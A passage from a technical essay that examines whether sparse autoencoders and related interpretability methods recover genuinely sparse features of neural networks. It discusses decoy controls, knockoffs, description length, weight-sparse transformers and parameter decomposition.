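A latent that doesn't reappear reliably across training runs can still describe something real. Gerasimov and colleagues planted 100 features in 32 dimensions, 20 of them in a single plane. Latents for the other 80 reappeared in nearly every run, but latents for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The SAEs found the right plane but divided it up differently each time.

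### Gaussian decoys

Replacing the activations with noise tests the sparsity prior more directly. The noise should have the same covariance as the real activations, because activations that vary mostly in a few directions are easy to reconstruct whether or not they contain sparse features. The method must also allow more latents to be active when reconstruction requires them, which rules out TopK.

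Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, trained SAEs of this kind on real activations from two vision models, SigLIP and DINOv2, and on matched Gaussian noise, using the same L1 penalty for both.

| Layer | Data | Average active latents | Variance left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP, layer 11 | Real | 223 | 9.6% |
| | Gaussian | 819 | 10.6% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | Real | 76 | 4.5% |
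| | Gaussian | 376 | 7.4% |

Li built the Gaussian SAEs as a control for a different experiment, but the comparison is some of the best evidence that an SAE can find sparsity as well as impose it. With the same penalty and covariance, the real activations needed only a fifth to a quarter as many latents as the Gaussian data. Something in the real activations beyond their covariance makes short descriptions possible, perhaps a set of separate features, or perhaps clusters or curves that the SAE has divided into pieces. A random network could also pass this test, since its activations are not Gaussian either.

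The main experiment tested whether latents from different training runs do the same thing. Li removed a latent's contribution from the vision model, then separately removed the contribution of its closest match in another SAE, and compared how the model's output changed. A pair passed if the two changes differed by at most half the size of the first. In three settings, 12%, 41% and 70% of pairs passed. None of the pairs with a frozen-decoder SAE passed, and only one of 5,120 pairs with a Gaussian SAE did.

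By contrast, frozen SAEs nearly passed the editing test, probably in part because that test trains a mask to choose which latents to swap, so it can assemble a successful edit from tens of thousands of imperfect latents. Li's test removes one latent with no adjustment. Passing Li's test still shows only that two SAEs agree, and they could agree on a latent with the wrong boundaries.

A decoy can also stand in for a single latent. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, used a statistical method called knockoffs to find latents associated with the sentiment of film reviews. For one latent x, scaled to have a variance of 1, a decoy is

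x̃ = (1 − s)x + √(2s − s²) × noise

where s is between 0 and 1 and the noise is normal with variance 1. The decoy has the same variance as x but no information about sentiment that x lacks. With many latents, the matrix version of this formula also preserves their covariances, so a decoy for "excellent" varies with the latent for "superb" just as the original does.

The test then has four steps:

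1. Fit one model that predicts sentiment from all the latents and all their decoys.
2. Score each latent by the size of its coefficient minus the size of its decoy's.
3. Count how many latents lose to their decoys by at least some margin. A latent with no information of its own about sentiment is as likely to win as to lose, so this count estimates how many of the winners won by luck.
4. Choose the smallest margin at which the estimated share of lucky winners is at most 10%.

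Enkhbayar tested the 512 most active latents of an SAE trained on Pythia-70M, using 4,096 sentences. The test kept 129, or 25%.

Enkhbayar describes the other 75% as noise or spurious correlations. This doesn't follow, because a latent that perfectly represents dates should fail a test for sentiment. Enkhbayar also interprets latents that lost badly to their decoys as misleading, although step 3 treats such losses as due to chance.

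The guarantee is also approximate because it requires decoys that are statistically interchangeable with the originals. Latents are never negative and are often exactly zero, and these decoys have neither property. The model in step 1 also has an L1 penalty. If two latents carry the same information, the penalty may leave only one of them with a nonzero coefficient, so the number of latents that survive partly reflects another sparsity prior.

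### What a direct test would need

None of these experiments estimates from the data how many features are active. The SAEs in this section all had their k, target L0 or penalty strength set in advance. A direct test would start with a method that estimates density, as the spike-and-slab prior did for economic forecasts. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso partly did this by comparing the similarity of latents at different values of L0.

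The method would then have to give the right answer on data with planted features, both sparse and dense. Gaussian noise is a useful control, but it can't serve as the dense case because it has no true features to recover. Once we rescale it to have equal variance in every direction, any rotation of the axes describes it equally well. A better dense case would have 100 features in 100 dimensions, all present on every input, with strengths drawn independently from a uniform distribution. Independent component analysis, an older method for finding independent directions, can in principle recover such features without assuming that they are sparse. If an SAE returned a short list of active latents for these data, the list would be wrong. The tests should also vary the noise level, because the economists' estimates shifted towards sparsity when the signal was weak.

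Finally, the test would need interventions, to rule out patterns that the network doesn't use.

| Part of the test | In statistics | For SAEs, in the experiments above |
|---|---|---|
| Density estimated from the data | Spike-and-slab regression | Only indirectly, by comparing values of L0 |
| Sparse planted truth | 5 or 10 of 100 predictors | Korznikov and colleagues, Chanin |
| Dense planted truth | All 100 predictors | Gaussian noise only |
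| Decoys with matching covariance | Knockoffs | Enkhbayar for labels, Li for whole layers |
| Interventions | Gene knockouts | Li, and the editing test |

Suppose a method that passed on the planted data estimated 60 active features per token in a trained network, 70 in a copy with random weights, and 300 in Gaussian noise with the same covariance. Most of the sparsity would then come from the text or the architecture, and little from training. If the estimate for the random copy were 250 instead, training would be the main source. If the estimate for the trained network were 300, the same as for the noise, the sparsity prior would be wrong for that network, even if its latents were readable.

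## Reasons for sparsity that do not depend on the world

Researchers may have other reasons to use a sparse method even if the world is dense or a trained network doesn't inherit the world's sparsity. Some of these only justify using the method, while others, if they hold up, would also justify believing that the parts it returns belong to the network.

### The bet on sparsity

In 2001 the statisticians Trevor Hastie, Robert Tibshirani and Jerome Friedman proposed the "bet on sparsity" principle. In Tibshirani's later wording, which Gelman quotes, L1 methods estimate the parameters efficiently if the truth is sparse in some basis, but no method can recover a dense truth "without a large amount of data per parameter". When data is limited, we may as well use L1 methods, since no alternative would work in the dense case.

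Betting on sparsity doesn't require believing that the world is sparse, only that we lose nothing if the bet is wrong. That is true for recovering the parameters, but not for every other goal. A wrong bet can also leave us with a confident wrong answer where we would otherwise have had none. The lasso can predict well in a dense setting while estimating the individual coefficients badly, as the title of *Bad estimation, good prediction* (Bratsberg, Thoresen and Goeman, 2025) indicates. An SAE that reconstructs activations accurately from the wrong latents has much the same problem.

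Gelman answers that in a dense setting we shouldn't want to recover the underlying model, because the truth is a continuous mix of effects and "there's no discrete thing to recover". He still uses sparse models because they are quicker to compute, easier to understand and often more stable. But he doesn't accept that they are needed to prevent overfitting, since strong shrinkage also prevents it.

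This is a good answer for someone modelling public opinion, but a less satisfying one for interpretability researchers, who usually want discrete parts. If a network's computation is a continuous mix, there are no true features for an SAE to miss or for its latents to match.

The bet also assumes that data are scarce, but researchers can produce as many activations as they like for learning the dictionary by running the network on more text. An SAE with 131,072 latents for 512 neurons has about 134 million weights. A billion tokens supply 512 billion activation values, about 3,800 per weight.

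More text doesn't help recover the codes, because every new activation vector adds another 131,072 unknowns. If the codes are dense, no method can recover them from the activations alone, so betting on sparsity is reasonable for very large dictionaries. The case for the bet is much weaker when a layer has no more features than dimensions, because independent component analysis can in principle recover dense features there. Tibshirani's argument also doesn't consider that researchers can read a network's weights and intervene on it.

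### What a reader can follow

Gelman's remark that sparse models are easier to understand is a reason to prefer them whether or not the world is sparse. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, give a version of this argument based on working memory. A dictionary of 25,000 latents contains about 312 million pairs, and nobody could keep track of how every pair interacts. They conclude that latents must be "independently additive", meaning that the explanation of several latents together is roughly the sum of their separate explanations. For example, someone who understands "big", "blue" and "ball" can understand "big blue ball" without further explanation.

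This requirement is different from a low L0. Twenty active latents form 190 pairs, and if each latent's effect depends on the others, the reader has to understand those pairs too. Two hundred latents whose effects add up could be easier to read, though more tedious. Readability therefore supports penalizing interactions at least as much as penalizing active latents.

This defence bases sparsity on the reader's limits, so the right amount depends on who is reading. An AI system that reads explanations for us might cope with far longer ones. Keeping an explanation short also makes it less accurate. In the earlier example of an outcome with one strong cause and 1,000 weak ones, the readable explanation includes only the strong cause and omits about 71% of the variance. That may be sensible if the researcher reports the 71%, but it gives us no reason to think that the omitted causes are absent.

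### The shortest description

Ayonrinde and colleagues would replace the sparsity penalty with description length, the number of bits it takes to send the activations to somebody else. The sender transmits the dictionary once, then a code for each input. For each active latent, the code has to state which latent it is and how strong it is, so

bits per input ≈ L0 × (B + log₂ D)

where D is the number of latents and B is the number of bits for one strength. A low L0 reduces the first factor, but usually requires a larger dictionary, which increases the second. Ayonrinde and colleagues compare three codes for GPT-2 activations, with B set to 7.

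| Code | Numbers sent per token | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 768 | 5,376 |
| SAE with 25,000 latents | 65 | 1,405 |
| One latent for every possible 128-token text | 1 | about 2,006 |

The paper gives 13,993 bits for the last code, apparently because it multiplies the terms in the brackets instead of adding them. The SAE's code is still the shortest, but the comparison slightly favors it because it explains only 93% of the variance, while the other codes are lossless.

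The size of the dictionary also matters more than it appears to in this table. Suppose we give each of a billion tokens its own latent. Identifying a token's latent takes only 30 bits, far fewer than the SAE needs. But the dictionary then has to store 768 numbers, or 5,376 bits, for every token, so we save nothing. The SAE's dictionary takes about 0.13 bits per token when spread over the same text.

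A clear advantage of description length over a sparsity penalty is that it can count against sparsity. An SAE with 25,000 latents gives a shorter code than the raw activations only if it uses at most 248 latents per token. If accurate reconstruction needed 400, the raw activations would be the shorter code.

Ayonrinde and colleagues tested this idea on images of handwritten digits. They trained SAEs of different widths and sparsities and compared those with the same reconstruction error. Narrow SAEs with many active latents learned small fragments of digits, and wide SAEs with very few active latents learned something close to whole digits from the dataset. An SAE between these extremes gave the shortest description, with latents for pen strokes that several digits share.

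A smaller example shows why the sparsest code need not be the shortest. Suppose A and B are each present on 10% of inputs. An SAE can have one latent for each, or it can have three latents, for A alone, B alone, and A and B together. Adding the third latent always lowers L0. The table counts only the bits needed to specify which latents are on, with each latent coded separately.

| How often A and B occur together | Two latents | Three latents |
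|---|---|---|
| 1% of inputs (independent) | L0 0.20, 0.938 bits | L0 0.19, 0.954 bits |
| 8% of inputs | L0 0.20, 0.938 bits | L0 0.12, 0.685 bits |

Minimizing description length therefore prevents some needless splitting, but not absorption. Suppose 10% of inputs mention an animal and a fifth of those mention a bird. Encoding separate latents for "animal" and "bird" takes 0.610 bits, while encoding "bird" and "any other animal" takes only 0.544. Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest arranging latents in trees, so that the code includes the state of "bird" only when "animal" is on. The natural pair then takes 0.541 bits, slightly less than the absorbed version, but this requires finding the right tree.

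The example with A and B also shows why a short description is poor evidence about the network. If we ran the network with the same weights on text where A and B rarely appeared together, the best dictionary would have two latents instead of three. Descriptions of a network's behaviour have a similar weakness. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* uses a toy model with known circuits to study a sparse tool that imitates several layers at once. The tool can replace a circuit of several steps with a sum of one-step circuits that gives the same answers.

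### Networks trained to be sparse

Another approach is to make the sparsity assumption true. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* trains models on Python code and, after each training step, sets all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, they searched each model for the smallest set of parts, called a circuit, that could do the task while all the other parts were frozen at their average activations. The circuits in a sparse model had about a sixteenth as many connections as those in a dense model with the same overall loss. Removing a circuit from the full model badly damaged the model's performance on the task.

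The circuit for closing strings has nine connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string. Another circuit works out how deeply a list is nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text. If so, a very long list should dilute the signal and cause mistakes, and it did when the researchers tested the full model. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistakes, which is some evidence that they use a similar method.

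Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as equally capable dense models, and the researchers don't expect the method to reach the most capable models. They also trained sparse models alongside dense ones, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated the change, the dense model switched marks too. They describe these results as preliminary.

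The connections are certain to be sparse, which the post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* gives as the method's main advantage. But a small circuit inside a sparse network can still be the wrong one. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained similar models on children's stories and mostly reproduced the smaller circuits. The same search also returned a circuit of about 30 parts for a nonsense task, compared with about ten for a sensible version. The nonsense task was to continue a sentence with "when" after a female name and "is" after a male one.

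Drori also used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". The two names in these sentences always had opposite genders, so a circuit could match the pronoun to the first name or choose the opposite gender to the second. When tested on sentences where both names had the same gender, the full model got 81% right, so it must mostly have used the first rule. Many of the circuits used the second rule and got nearly all the same-gender sentences wrong. Drori attributes this to the search, not to sparse training. A commenter who works on parameter decomposition suggested that this happens because, if we can delete any parts we like, we can pick ones whose effects cancel as needed.

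In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested single weights instead of searching for circuits. They removed a weight, had a language model describe where the predictions changed, and turned the description into a rule. They then restored the weight only where the rule applied. A weight passed if this repaired at least 75% of the damage on new text, and restoring it everywhere else repaired at most 25%. In two sparse models, 15% and 9.6% of the non-zero weights passed reliably, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models.

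This is good evidence that sparse training makes weights easier to interpret. Part of the gap may come from measurement, though, because few single weights in the dense models had a large enough effect to test well. The result also means that at least 85% of the surviving weights had no short description that passed. Ordinary networks can have fairly small circuits too, as Arora and colleagues found with neurons.

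### Dividing up the weights

Parameter decomposition looks for sparse parts in the weights of an ordinary network without retraining it. The reasoning, as *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) puts it, is that training writes a network's mechanisms into its weights, so that is the natural place to look for them. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the first version, which required researchers to guess how many parts each input uses. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, removed that requirement. Their method works as follows:

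1. Write each weight matrix as a sum of subcomponents, each of which reads one direction in the activations and writes to one direction.
2. Train a helper network to give every subcomponent an importance g between 0 and 1 on each input.
3. Multiply each subcomponent by a random number between its g and 1, and run the network.
4. Penalise any change in the output, and also penalise high values of g.

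A subcomponent with g = 0 may be fully on, fully off or anywhere in between, so the output has to stay the same for every combination of these settings across the unimportant subcomponents. This is much stricter than requiring the output to stay the same when they are all deleted at once. If two subcomponents cancel, we can delete both without changing the output, but not one alone, so both have to count as important.

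The stricter test also discourages splitting the weights into a separate set for every input, each producing the right output for that input alone. Such a lookup table would pass a test that deletes all the unused sets together. It fails the stricter test because that test switches on some of the unused sets at random, and they interfere with the one in use.

These methods have also passed a test on models with parts known to be dense, which the SAE experiments in the last section lacked. Bushnaq and colleagues took the toy model of superposition and added a matrix that passes on two numbers unchanged, so the model uses the whole matrix on nearly every input. They allowed 20 subcomponents for this matrix, and the method used two. In another toy model, it represented a matrix with 50 subcomponents that were all active together. When they set the penalty too high, it wrongly divided this matrix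 into about 100 pieces, but the mistake was visible because the importance values fell well below 1 and the output error rose.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applied a successor method to a language model with 67 million parameters. The method trains against both random combinations and combinations chosen to do as much damage as possible. The resulting decomposition had about 10,000 subcomponents in use, and an average of 205 mattered for any one token. Two that make the model attend to recent tokens mattered on more than 96% of tokens, so the penalty did not force every subcomponent to matter only rarely. Raising the number of available subcomponents eightfold left the number in use at 6,500 to 7,000, whereas transcoders used nearly all the extra latents they were given.

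The description is far from complete. With only the important subcomponents switched on, the model's loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the full model had reached after about 12% of its training. A short search for the most damaging combination of the supposedly unimportant parts changed the predictions moderately, with a KL divergence (a measure of the difference between two sets of predictions) of 0.83. A search 16 times as long raised this to 40. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that some fragility is acceptable, because an extensive search can add up tiny effects from parts that hardly matter, but they don't know how much fragility is too much.

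In the earlier example of self-repair, the method could get a perfect score and still mark the backup part as important and the part that normally supplies the score as unimportant. No combination of removals would expose the error.

The method also assumes that a network uses only some of its mechanisms on each input, and treats a subcomponent as simple because it has one direction in and one out. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that this is only a stand-in for the simplicity of a computation, and that some subcomponents seemed to serve two unrelated functions. To test editing, they changed one subcomponent so that the model completed emoticons with a surprised face. The edit worked, but ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples had fewer side effects, even though they had picked a task that suited their method.

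### What would count against each defence

| Defence | Evidence against it | Would success show that the parts are the network's own? |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on sparsity | Another method recovers dense features from the same data | No |
| Readability | Readers predict the network equally well from a longer explanation | No |
| Description length | A denser code is shorter at the same accuracy | No, because the best code changes with the text |
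| Sparse training | Circuits fail to predict the full model on new inputs | Yes, but for a network built to be sparse |
| Parameter decomposition | Removing "unimportant" parts changes the output | Partly, because compensating parts can still mislead it |

Researchers already have some of this evidence. Drori's circuits failed on new inputs, and the longer search found damaging combinations of unimportant subcomponents. Neither result is conclusive, since a better search or decomposition might fix the problem.

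The defences also justify different amounts of sparsity. Ayonrinde and colleagues found that the description of their digits was shortest at a moderate L0, but a reader in a hurry might want fewer parts, and a reader who needs to predict rare failures might want many more.

Readability would be the simplest defence of sparsity to test with people. But many of the interpretability scores in this field come from language models that judge descriptions or pick out the example that doesn't belong, and what a language model can follow may be a poor guide to what a person can follow.
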